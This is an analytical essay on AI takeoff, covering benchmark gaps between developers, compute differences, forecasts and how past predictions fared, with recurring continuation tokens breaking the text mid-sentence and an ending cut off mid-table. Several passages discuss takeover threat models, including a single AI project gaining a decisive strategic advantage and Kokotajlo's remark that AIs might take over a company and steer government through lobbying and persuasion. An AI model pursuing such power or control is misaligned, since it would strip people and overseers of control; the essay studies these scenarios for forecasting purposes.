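If a secret usually takes six months to leak, a leader at today's pace can build up six months of private progress, and one moving ten times as fast can build up sixty months' worth by today's standards. Leaks might also speed up, since AI could help with hacking and with working out how a rival's system was made. But staff may leak less if AI does most of the research, because an engineer who leaves might not know how the latest improvements work. Ties between companies would still limit some leads. For example, Google owns part of Anthropic and supplies it with chips, so it benefits when Anthropic does well.

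### How far apart developers are now

The most data is available on the gap between open-weight models and closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap from January 2023 to October 2025 was slightly smaller, at three months.

Epoch AI measured the gap by taking the best open model on each day and finding the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of repeated samples of the benchmark results. When the open model's estimated score had to be higher, the gap rose from four months to six. The average difference was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.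 OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the four-month figure may understate how far behind open models are.

The measured gap also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. This is perhaps because developers of open models tune them more heavily to the public tests. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model was 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity, and open models were about 7 months behind in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

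A project can also match a rival's model within months and still be far behind the best model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, with a score of 51 on another combined index. By then, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

A local takeoff requires one company to lead its closest rival, and none of these figures measures that lead. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough comparison of models that companies had released by late May 2026.

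| Developer | Model | Released | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 |
| Moonshot (open weights) | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

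The intervals of the four American companies overlap so much that their order is uncertain. The lead also changed quickly. Google's February model scored slightly higher than the one OpenAI had released two weeks before, and OpenAI moved ahead again two weeks later with GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI had beaten Claude Opus 4.7's score six weeks before Anthropic released that model. Judging by released models, the leading companies were weeks apart. They still seemed close in November, when Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest models were within nine points of each other on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3.

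The real lead may be much larger than release dates suggest, or belong to a different company. The table leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, which is stronger than Opus 4.7 and was already in use by Anthropic's staff in March. If one company releases each model a month after finishing it and another waits five months, they can appear level while the second is four months ahead. Only the companies know when their staff started using each model, and those dates would be far more useful for judging locality than another public benchmark.

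### Gaps in computing power

Models can also be close in capability when their developers have very different access to chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but argued that the United States would keep an advantage because it had more advanced chips and far more computing power.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centres with the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye used satellite photographs of cooling equipment to estimate how much power Huawei's buildings in Inner Mongolia could supply to computers, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site's working chips were equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely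 used AI chip, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

This compares two sites, not two countries or two AI projects. A company can spread its work over several data centres, and a data centre's owner can rent chips to someone else. National comparisons give very different ratios. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Nvidia to produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. But Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put total data-centre capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, a ratio of about 2.3. Their figures measure electrical power, so a building full of old or ordinary servers counts as much as one full of the best AI chips if both draw the same power.

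The difference in chips will matter more once AI does most of the research, because chips then determine how many AI researchers a project can run. Suppose the follower in the earlier example still automates its research after four months, but has a fourteenth of the leader's chips. If λ is 0.5, a fourteenth of the researchers make progress about 27% as fast, so automation speeds up the follower's research 2.7 times instead of ten times. After a year the gap is about 99 months of today's progress instead of 40, and it is still growing. A follower that keeps up while people do the research could therefore fall behind once AI does it, even if its models are equally good.

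### A decisive advantage from a gradual takeoff

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could gain the ability to take over the world without a sudden jump. He accepted Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would gain that ability, whether or not the project used it.

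Kokotajlo claimed that since the Industrial Revolution, a country with a 30-year technological lead could have conquered everyone else. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should give the same advantage, and leads of that size are fairly common in technology. He thought an AI project could keep its lead because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which wouldn't speed up nearly as much as research. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

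People often objected that a single project can't innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied that it can pull ahead without doing so. Suppose twenty companies each discover ten useful ideas a year, and all but one publish everything. The secretive company makes only a twentieth of the discoveries, but it gains 200 ideas a year, its own and everyone else's, while each of the others gains 190.

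A few months after writing this, Kokotajlo realised that he had made a serious mistake. His 2021 *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. After five years, the secretive company in the example has 50 more ideas than the others, a lead of about three months at the rate they gain new ones. If everyone then becomes ten times as fast, the company's lead shrinks to ten days, because the others can now gain 50 ideas in that time without stealing any.

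Kokotajlo compared competing AI projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As the cars accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars at once, the gap in time shrinks. Similarly, a project's lead in calendar time shrinks when most progress comes from ideas that everyone shares, and shrinks less when each project has to develop its own.

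He still thought a decisive advantage was possible if research was concentrated enough, and guessed that 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a single company. If the secretive company makes 30% of the 200 yearly discoveries instead of 5%, its lead after five years is about two years, not three months. A tenfold speed-up would cut that lead to about eleven weeks, but the company would add about five months to it every year. Whether this is enough depends on how long takeoff lasts and how large a lead the company needs. Nobody has published estimates of each company's share of important AI discoveries, including secret ones.

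The comparison with countries has other weaknesses. A great power starts with a large share of the world's resources. A project that spends a billion dollars a year has about a hundred-thousandth of world output and would have to double about seventeen times to match the whole. A 30-year lead that is enough for Britain might not be enough for a company. Kokotajlo answered with Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico with a tiny force and ruled it within three years. But Cortés had many thousands of local allies, and European diseases killed a large part of the population, so technology alone doesn't explain his success.

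Advanced weapons also depend on the economy around them. Kokotajlo imagined sending the Germany of 1939 back to 1910, where he thought it could beat the whole world. A critic replied that its tanks would run out of fuel, because the world of 1910 couldn't supply enough. An AI project with advanced designs but no factories could have a similar problem, unless its advantage was in software, persuasion or hacking.

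The rest of the world could also pool its research to compete with the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, because much of the progress in AI comes from a few people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. That is true, but a coalition of forty governments would concentrate power much less than one company would, and many people who worry about a local takeoff would welcome it.

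According to Kokotajlo, Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress were faster. He doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight its government if it could gain control of the government through lobbying and persuasion, and that AIs might already have taken over the company. Their disagreement is therefore partly about politics, and a forecast of which company will have the best model in 2028 wouldn't settle it without a judgment about how well governments can supervise that company.

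Chan and colleagues also warn that a country could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. But they note that the spread of AI to others could preserve checks on that country's power, and that better defences could even make the world more stable. A lead can be dangerous without being decisive, because a rival that expects to be helpless in four months has a reason to attack now, even if it has overestimated the leader.

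## How earlier predictions about takeoff have fared

People have argued about fast and local takeoff for long enough that some of their predictions can now be checked. A correct prediction supports a view only if the rival view made it less likely. Suppose that in 2020 one person expected a fast takeoff and another a slow one, and both gave a 90% chance that AI would write most of the code at a leading AI company by 2026. Both were right, so the result doesn't favor either view. If the second person had said 30%, the result would have been three times as likely on the first view as on the second, which would move someone who started undecided to 75% confidence in the first view.

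### The side predictions of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky also made many smaller claims about how AI would develop during their debate about AI takeoff. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong post, tried to score them. Its author used only the 2013 book of the debate, which includes a live 2011 rematch, to avoid picking out famous hits and misses. The author kept only claims on which strong evidence had since arrived, mostly ones that Hanson or Yudkowsky had made more than once. Most had no probabilities attached, so the author asked whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened over the next fifteen years.

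| Yudkowsky's side of the claim | Who did better |
|---|---|
| Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky |
| AI will come before computer copies of human brains | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| AIs won't easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson |
| Improvements in one AI project won't help others much | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson |
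| Human knowledge matters little next to the right design | Too unclear to call |
| Simple designs will work across many fields | No clear prediction found |

The author concluded that Hanson probably did a little better, though on some readings the two tied and on others Hanson clearly won. The last row is included because Yudkowsky later said he had come closer than Hanson to predicting general systems like GPT-3. He remembered arguing that people design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex", but the author searched the book and couldn't find that argument.

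The prediction about computing power matters most for whether AI will take off in one place. Yudkowsky estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human. If so, a takeoff could start on a home computer. Instead, the computing power used to train machine-learning systems doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, and the best systems came from people who could pay for it. Someone who agrees with Byrnes could reply that today's AI needs so many chips only because it lacks the right algorithm.

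The score of three to two also depends on how the author divided the claims. Yudkowsky doubted that AIs would exchange knowledge because he thought their designs were too different, and he gave much the same reason for doubting that projects would share improvements. If these count as one claim, the score is two to two.

Commenters disputed both verdicts. One pointed out that companies train most new language models from scratch and that two separately trained models can't simply pool what they have learned. Others answered that researchers can train one model on another's outputs, and have joined vision models to language models with little compute. Another thought the author had misread Yudkowsky, who was referring to what an AI learns about its own thinking, not design ideas that people publish. On that reading, the spread of the transformer isn't evidence against his view.

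They also argued about computing power. One commenter thought researchers in 2008 would have got further with the 2017 transformer paper than with today's chips. The author replied that from 2012 to 2020, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model on one standard image-recognition task by a factor of 44, while the computing used in each large training run grew more than 10,000-fold. Another complaint was that the scoring was too kind to Hanson, because his enthusiasm for Cyc implied that a simple network trained on raw text shouldn't work at all.

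One commenter would say only that Yudkowsky was clearly ahead on how soon AI would arrive and how general it would be, and Hanson on the importance of computing power, huge investment and large projects that sell to the world. That seems the fairest assessment, but it leaves the main question open because all this evidence comes from before takeoff.

### The olympiad bet

When Christiano and Yudkowsky argued in 2021, they wanted a bet that would settle before the end of the world. Yudkowsky recalls in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that he named several events he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including average programmers earning $10 million a year, someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model, and a four-year doubling of world output before the end. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and thought the $10 trillion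 model would come only after the danger had passed.

Christiano was willing to bet on economic growth. In the same thread, he gave a 25% chance that automation would cause four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could collect before 2045 only once the end was clearly near, which Christiano admitted was unsatisfying. They also looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could take a risk too, but found no clear disagreement.

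Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual six-problem contest for school students. Christiano set the terms in early 2022. In at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest had to be capable of winning a gold medal within the contest's time limits. Christiano gave this a probability of 8%. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, normally problem 6, in at least one of those years. Yudkowsky didn't give a number for that.

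In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. OpenAI's model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools or internet access (*OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*). OpenAI also said it had not built the model specially for the olympiad (*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*). There was some argument about the deadline, because both men had at times talked about the end of 2025. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked to use the stricter condition that the AI existed before the contest. The market resolved to yes, and he confirmed it.

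Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano did, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in his favor. If every AI had failed, the ratio would have been only 1.1 in Christiano's favor (92% divided by 84%). Christiano wrote beforehand that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. A ratio of 2 would raise it to 46%, close to his estimate. One commenter proposed a ratio of about 1.05, since neither man had thought about the olympiad for long. That ratio would raise the probability only to 31%.

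The smaller change is closer to right for takeoff. Christiano's main claim is that progress is smooth in crowded fields, but few people had been investing in theorem proving, and there was hardly any trend to break. He also said that a gold without the hardest problem would change his view less, and neither model solved that problem. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the contest was unusual, with five easy or medium problems and one very hard one, so the models showed better reliability but no new ability. Christiano had warned in 2022 that an AI with four attempts would quite likely get one easy year.

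Progress toward gold was also fairly gradual. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems earned a silver by solving four problems, but people first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, as the programmer Simon Willison notes. Christiano lost the bet, but a silver one year and a gold the next seem to fit his view of progress better than Yudkowsky's.

Both men also gave the result too low a probability. A commenter on the 2022 post reported finding the prediction market at 58% and betting it down to 40%. Even 40% was 2.5 times Yudkowsky's probability. The bet is therefore better evidence that both underestimated AI at mathematics than that Yudkowsky is right about takeoff.

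### Christiano's test so far

World output is still growing at roughly its usual 3% a year, which adds up to less than 13% over four years, so neither the four-year doubling nor the one-year doubling in Christiano's test has happened. The test is still open, but there is little time left for a slow result if superhuman AI is close. If growth is 3% in 2025 and 2026 and the first one-year doubling begins in January 2029, output would have to grow by about 37% in each of 2027 and 2028 for takeoff to count as slow. If the one-year doubling begins in January 2028 instead, output would have to grow by about 83% in 2027.

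Christiano's own probability of fast takeoff has risen. A commenter on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* says they once gave fast takeoff a 30% chance by this test and would now give it 40–50%. The commenter is almost certainly Christiano, because they refer to "this post" as their own, and both the test and the 30% are his. The comment dates from when he thought AI's revenue was in the billions of dollars.

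The comment explains where the line between slow and fast takeoff falls. If AI is a perfect substitute for people and its output triples every year, total output doubles in the year AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Total output also doubles over the previous four years, as AI's output rises from almost nothing to the human level, with some help from ordinary growth. Takeoff is therefore slow if AI's output less than triples each year and fast if it more than triples. Christiano thought it was growing faster than that at the time, but he expected it to slow down because people and AI are more productive together, chips take time to build, and investment can't keep rising so fast. Takeoff could still be fast if AI worked mostly on AI research, which employs few people, and sped it up long before it affected the wider economy.

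He put almost all the extra probability on worlds close to the line. His probability for a very abrupt jump, which he called "teleportation" after an example of Rob Bensinger's, had fallen below 10%. Quoting only the rise to 40–50% would make it look as if he had moved towards Yudkowsky, although he had moved away from him on the question of a jump.

In November 2026, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. The forecast is about when AI will arrive and how powerful it will be, not about economic growth, so it doesn't replace the 40–50%. But if such an AI arrived in 2027 and the economy soon began doubling every year, the takeoff would count as fast by his test.

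### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts often enough to have its own track record. That record begins with *AI 2027*, in which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario where AI reaches superintelligence in 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later.

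| Date | What the project said |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for AGI, with later medians |
| February 2026 | Measurable progress has been about 65% as fast as in the scenario |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Forecasts are slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gives even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 |
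| November 2026 | All the authors think a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027 |

The February figure comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). At 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported the change in April. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had hardly moved, though they had added forecasting methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

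Lifland and colleagues published their new forecast on November 10, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic came out. Besides the 2027 date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, they give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They assume in both cases that nobody deliberately slows AI down much.

Their main evidence is METR's assessment. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives METR's central estimate of the speed-up as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, as METR guesses, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues also reach 1.7, and calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, they had used their own model to forecast the chance of a speed-up that large in November,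 and got a probability under 4% even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive in the group.

They then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend what staff say about how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the levels of automation that Anthropic reports | Late 2027 |
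| Extend the growth in research speed per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson that assumes a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic, so they could easily be wrong together. The February date is the least reliable because it comes from the rare runs in which AI sped up research unusually early, and it treats the 1.7 as a precise measurement by METR. If the true overall figure is 1.1, the low end of METR's range, AI's part is a speed-up of only about 8%, and there is little speed-up to explain. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

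Within a few months, the project has gone from judging its scenario too fast to judging its model too slow. Mowshowitz thinks the new forecasts move in the right direction, but he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He adds that much of this change should have come months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how quickly they were moving.

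If the 1.7 is roughly right, it still favours the view that the feedback loop is strong. Even people who expected a strong loop gave that result a probability of less than 4%, but people who expected a weak loop would presumably have given it a lower one.

Ege Erdil, who worked on the estimates of r for chess and other software, expects the wider effects of AI to take much longer. His median estimate for full automation is 2040 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

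AI could take over AI research years before it could do every other job, so that date doesn't directly contradict a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. But Erdil's forecast comes from a conversation with Kokotajlo that was published three weeks after METR's report, so it's unlikely that they differ because Erdil missed the report.

### Disagreements that should be clearer by the end of 2028

Kokotajlo and Erdil have also given probabilities for an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts it at about 20%, according to Patel, and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is at least 2.5 in Kokotajlo's favour, and if it doesn't, it is at least 1.6 in Erdil's. Erdil also expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store by next year, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. These advances wouldn't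 show whose forecasts are better, because Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year, which could presumably do both.

If METR repeated its study of Anthropic's pace in late 2027, the result would test the feedback loop more directly. If AI research is close to fully automated, progress should be far more than twice as fast as before 2025. If AI has given a large but one-off boost, the pace should be about the same as now, or lower as ideas get harder to find. Forecasts of the pace would be more useful if both camps wrote them down before the new study.

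Growth in world output could test Christiano's 2018 view against Yudkowsky's. A year of 15% growth caused by automation, while people were still clearly in control, would count heavily against Yudkowsky, who expects about 5% until the end. Growth of 3% in a year when AI was already doing all the research at AI companies would count against Christiano's original expectation. AI companies' revenue may give an earlier sign. Christiano thinks a slow takeoff is very likely if that revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars before AI transforms the world, but he is much less sure if it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions.

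Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views on locality both allow for small gaps between the leading companies while people do most of the research, so today's small gaps aren't evidence for either. If AI is doing nearly all the research by the end of 2028 and the second-best company still matches the leader's internal models within a few months, Hanson's view will have passed a much harder test than any in the 2023 scoring. If instead no other company could match models the leader had built a year earlier, that would be the first strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

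## How to check whether a view rests on the listed arguments

Most of the events that would distinguish Hanson's view from Yudkowsky's are still a year or more away. We can study AI Impacts' puzzle about missing considerations now, because it concerns people's reasons. AI Impacts invited people who expect a local, fast takeoff to check their reasons against its list, but gave no method. These steps are one way to do it.

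1. Write down the claim and the probability you give it. "AI will take off fast" is too vague. "Within two years of human-level AI, one company will be at least a year ahead of all the others" is precise enough for somebody else to judge later. Also write down the probability you would give if you knew only how new technologies usually develop.
2. Write down your reasons before reading anyone else's list.
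3. Match each reason to a listed argument, and mark those that have no match.
4. For each matched argument, suppose it turned out to be wrong, and write down the probability you would then give.
5. Work out how much of your view these arguments explain, and record what is left over.

People need to write down their reasons before they read the list, because reading it can change their view. One reader of Grace's 2018 post reported moving "quite strongly towards continuous takeoff" from a position of ignorance. Someone who reads eleven arguments will also recognise several of them, and can easily mistake recognising an argument for having relied on it.

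The list must also cover the claim being checked. AI Impacts' arguments all concern a jump, so a claim about speed or concentration needs other lists as well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a more recent review, examines how quickly capabilities will improve once AI matches people at key cognitive tasks, and whether anyone could see this in time to respond. It treats the spread of AI through the economy as a related but separate question.

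### An example in odds

The last step is easiest to do with odds, because you can multiply the effects of independent arguments on them. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 60% means odds of 60/40, or 1.5.

Suppose Ana first gave a local, fast takeoff a 5% chance and now gives it 60%. Her odds have risen from 5/95 to 60/40, a factor of 28.5. Three of her reasons are on AI Impacts' list.

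| Argument | Her probability if it failed | Odds | Factor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Intelligence explosion | 50% | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| One algorithm | 27% | 0.375 | 4 |
| Hominid variation | 54% | 1.15 | 1.3 |

Each factor is her present odds of 1.5 divided by the odds she would have without that argument. Multiplied together, the factors come to 7.8, which would raise her probability from 5% to only 29%. Reaching 60% would take another factor of about 3.7, which the arguments she has written down don't account for.

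Ana should also count the arguments that lower her probability. If she accepts that large leads between companies are rare, and this halves her odds, her reasons for expecting a takeoff have to offset that, so the unexplained factor doubles to about 7.3.

### What the unexplained factor could be

The factor of 3.7 might come from an argument that nobody has written down, but Ana should rule out some duller explanations first.

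Her numbers may be wrong. If she really started at 10%, the total factor is 13.5 and the unexplained part falls to 1.7. Few people could say with confidence whether they started at 5% or 10%, so an unexplained factor below about 2 means very little.

She may also have started much higher without noticing. *Continuity Assumptions* suggests that people's intuitions about smooth and sudden change are deep-seated, come more from how they do mathematics than from specific observations, and change little in response to individual pieces of evidence. If Ana has always found sudden change natural, her true starting point might be 16%, and the three arguments then take her from there to 60%. Someone who started at 1% and gave the same arguments the same weight would end at 7%. Because they differ only in where they started, they could discuss hominids at length without finding out why they disagree.

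Ana's 60% may also have been her probability only that AI will improve very quickly. If she thinks there is then a 50% chance that one project would pull far ahead, her probability for a fast, local takeoff is 30%, close to the 29% that the listed arguments lead to. She can check this by giving separate probabilities for speed and for locality.

Part of the factor may be deference to other people. Ana can ask what she would believe if she learned that the researchers she most respects had all gone back to 5%. In a 2019 discussion on LessWrong, one commenter basically accepted the arguments for slow takeoff but hadn't fully moved towards them, because many people still believed in a fast one. Deferring can be sensible, since other people may know something, but it weakens AI Impacts' inference. If ten people report 60%, and nine of them would fall to 29% if they set aside the others' views,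 at most one is likely to have an argument that the list lacks.

Overlap between arguments can also distort the total, because the fourth step removes only one argument at a time. If hominid variation and the intelligence explosion each give Ana enough reason to expect rapid progress, she loses little confidence by giving up just one. She should therefore also suppose that both are wrong. If that lowers her probability to 17%, the two arguments together multiply her odds by about 7. Combined with the factor of 4 from the one-algorithm argument, this fully accounts for her estimate.

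If a large factor remains after all this, Ana may well have a reason that isn't on the list. She should try to write it up as the short page that AI Impacts asked for, which will also show whether it is really a reason.

### Stated reasons and real ones

People often invent reasons after reaching a conclusion. Someone might read a vivid story at nineteen, come to expect a fast takeoff, and collect the arguments for it over the next ten years. The fourth step can't detect this, because it relies on people's guesses about how they would react if an argument failed.

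One test is whether someone's view changed when an argument for it got weaker. For example, early language models weakened the argument that AGI can't come in a version that works poorly. Anyone who gave that as their main reason in 2018 should since have lowered their probability of a fast takeoff, unless something else raised it. If they didn't lower it and can't name anything else that raised it, their view probably didn't rest on that argument.

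Even sincere arguments usually leave out premises. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract the reasoning about AI's risks and effects from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of the 1,943 conclusions it found, 76% rested on at least one premise that the speaker hadn't stated. Speakers nearly always stated their forecasts, but they left out about a third of their claims about causes and about 40% of their definitions. These omissions matter for takeoff because a forecast like "One company will get there first and take over" depends mostly on what would stop the second company from catching up.

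The models filled in the missing premises on the assumption that each speaker meant to be coherent. A premise supplied this way would make the argument work, but the speaker may not believe it. Koçak and colleagues also point out that the reasoning people express may not be the private reasoning that led to their opinion.

A short summary has a similar problem, because its author may have left out the part that convinced people. To check a summary, someone who rejects the view can restate it in their own words, and someone who holds the view can correct the restatement until they would sign it.

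Yudkowsky and Christiano did a little of this in 2021. Yudkowsky said that, as he understood Christiano's view, a valuable idea could stay secret only because the industry was tiny and the invention was worth almost nothing directly. Christiano thought instead that making something valuable generally takes many separate pieces of knowledge, and that the more people have searched an area, the more confident one can be that no small idea will do much better. Arguing against Yudkowsky's version would have left most of Christiano's reasoning unaddressed.

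The reactions to Grace's list show how much a summary can leave out. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Yudkowsky says the list raised the level of the debate by a lot. But he couldn't see how the reply that evolution wasn't selecting for scientific ability answers the hominid argument. He could imagine one detailed argument behind this reply, but didn't know whether it was the one Grace meant.

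Soares said that people usually applied the word "discontinuity" to misreadings of his position. He expected people to build AI in many different ways, and some new kinds of system to improve extremely steeply from the moment they started working, as Google's search engine did when it went from not working to working a little. He didn't think the main issue was whether a system leaps ahead while it learns. Grace replied that by a discontinuity she usually meant one system doing much better than the system before it. Soares's steep new systems could easily do that, so they agreed more about the word's meaning than he had thought. They still disagreed about how likely such a system is.

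This check takes a lot of the holder's time, and it tests only whether the opponent understands the stated argument. The holder may have come to the view for some other reason.

### The thread that asked for rebuttals

The 2019 LessWrong discussion is a real example of the third step. About fourteen months after Christiano and AI Impacts published their surveys, a user asked where the rebuttals were. The user had seen none that was convincing, longer than a comment, or by an established researcher, and wrote that the longer this lasted, the less weight they would give the possibility that believers in fast takeoff were right.

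Rob Bensinger answered for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked. He said its researchers still disagreed with Christiano but had been too busy to write a full reply. Yudkowsky's long reply came in late 2021, so the lack of one for more than three years had not been a sign of agreement.

Bensinger gave two factors behind MIRI's view and said the list was far from complete. Some people there, including Soares, suspected the world might already have much more hardware than AGI would need (a hardware overhang). They also tended to think AGI would be something new and depend on new insights. He compared the dispute to two people in the early twentieth century arguing about a nuclear bomb before they understood the physics. One imagines a better kind of TNT and the other a small sun, so they expect very different things from it.

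Other people in the thread added reasons of their own.

| Reason | Is it on AI Impacts' list? |
|---|---|
| AGI will be new and depend on new insights (Bensinger) | Yes, under one algorithm and starting high |
| There may already be far more hardware than AGI needs (Bensinger) | Partly, under deployment scaling and train versus test |
| New kinds of system will improve much more steeply (Soares) | Partly, under one algorithm |
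| A slightly better learner chooses better things to learn, and the advantage compounds | Partly, under hominid variation |
| AI that can just improve on itself will soon be far more powerful | Yes, under intelligence explosion |
| The modern world is full of tools that an AGI could use | No |
| If progress is steep enough, a two-month lead could be decisive without any jump | No |

Bensinger's point about new insights matches the one-algorithm argument well but not perfectly. Bensinger claimed that AGI would be new, whereas the one-algorithm argument is about simplicity, and something can be new without being simple. The idea that AGI would belong to an especially novel class is listed under "starting high", so Bensinger's point is split between two entries.

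The overhang was closer to being new. AI Impacts had promised a section on jumps caused by hardware, but the page doesn't contain one. The two closest entries are about what happens when a company can make many copies of an AI. Neither covers how much hardware AGI would need compared with how much exists, which is what Soares and the others disagreed about.

Bensinger's two factors also depend on each other, because spare hardware can't cause a jump by itself. Suppose someone at 60% would fall to 20% without the new insight and to 30% without the spare hardware. Those changes reduce the odds by factors of 6 and 3.5, which multiply to 21. But the hardware does nothing without the insight, so losing both would also leave them at 20%, a reduction of only 6. Multiplying the separate reductions would therefore overstate how much of the view the two factors explain and hide most of any unexplained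 remainder.

The commenter who raised the point about tools argued that an AGI could have done very little in the Stone Age, somewhat more in 1995, and a great deal today, because it would now have far more tools and information to use. The same commenter made the points about learning and the two-month lead, and warned that these were personal intuitions that might not match the views of confident believers in fast takeoff.

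The two reasons missing entirely from the list concern how much an AI could do or how fast it could pull ahead. The list covers only jumps, and neither reason requires one. Seven reasons from one thread are a small sample, but they suggest the list's narrow scope explains part of AI Impacts' puzzle.

### Maps of the arguments

One participant in the thread suggested breaking AI Impacts' list into its basic features, working out what each one predicts, and looking for gaps. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) reports a later attempt at something like this on a larger scale, a map of the disagreements about catastrophic risks from AI that extends an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. Each box in the map is a question. An arrow from one box to another means that learning the answer to the first should change the probabilities of the answers to the second, whether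 or not the first causes the second.

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes the part of the map on takeoff, which leads to four outputs. The project filled in these outputs for three well-known views and for a sceptic.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
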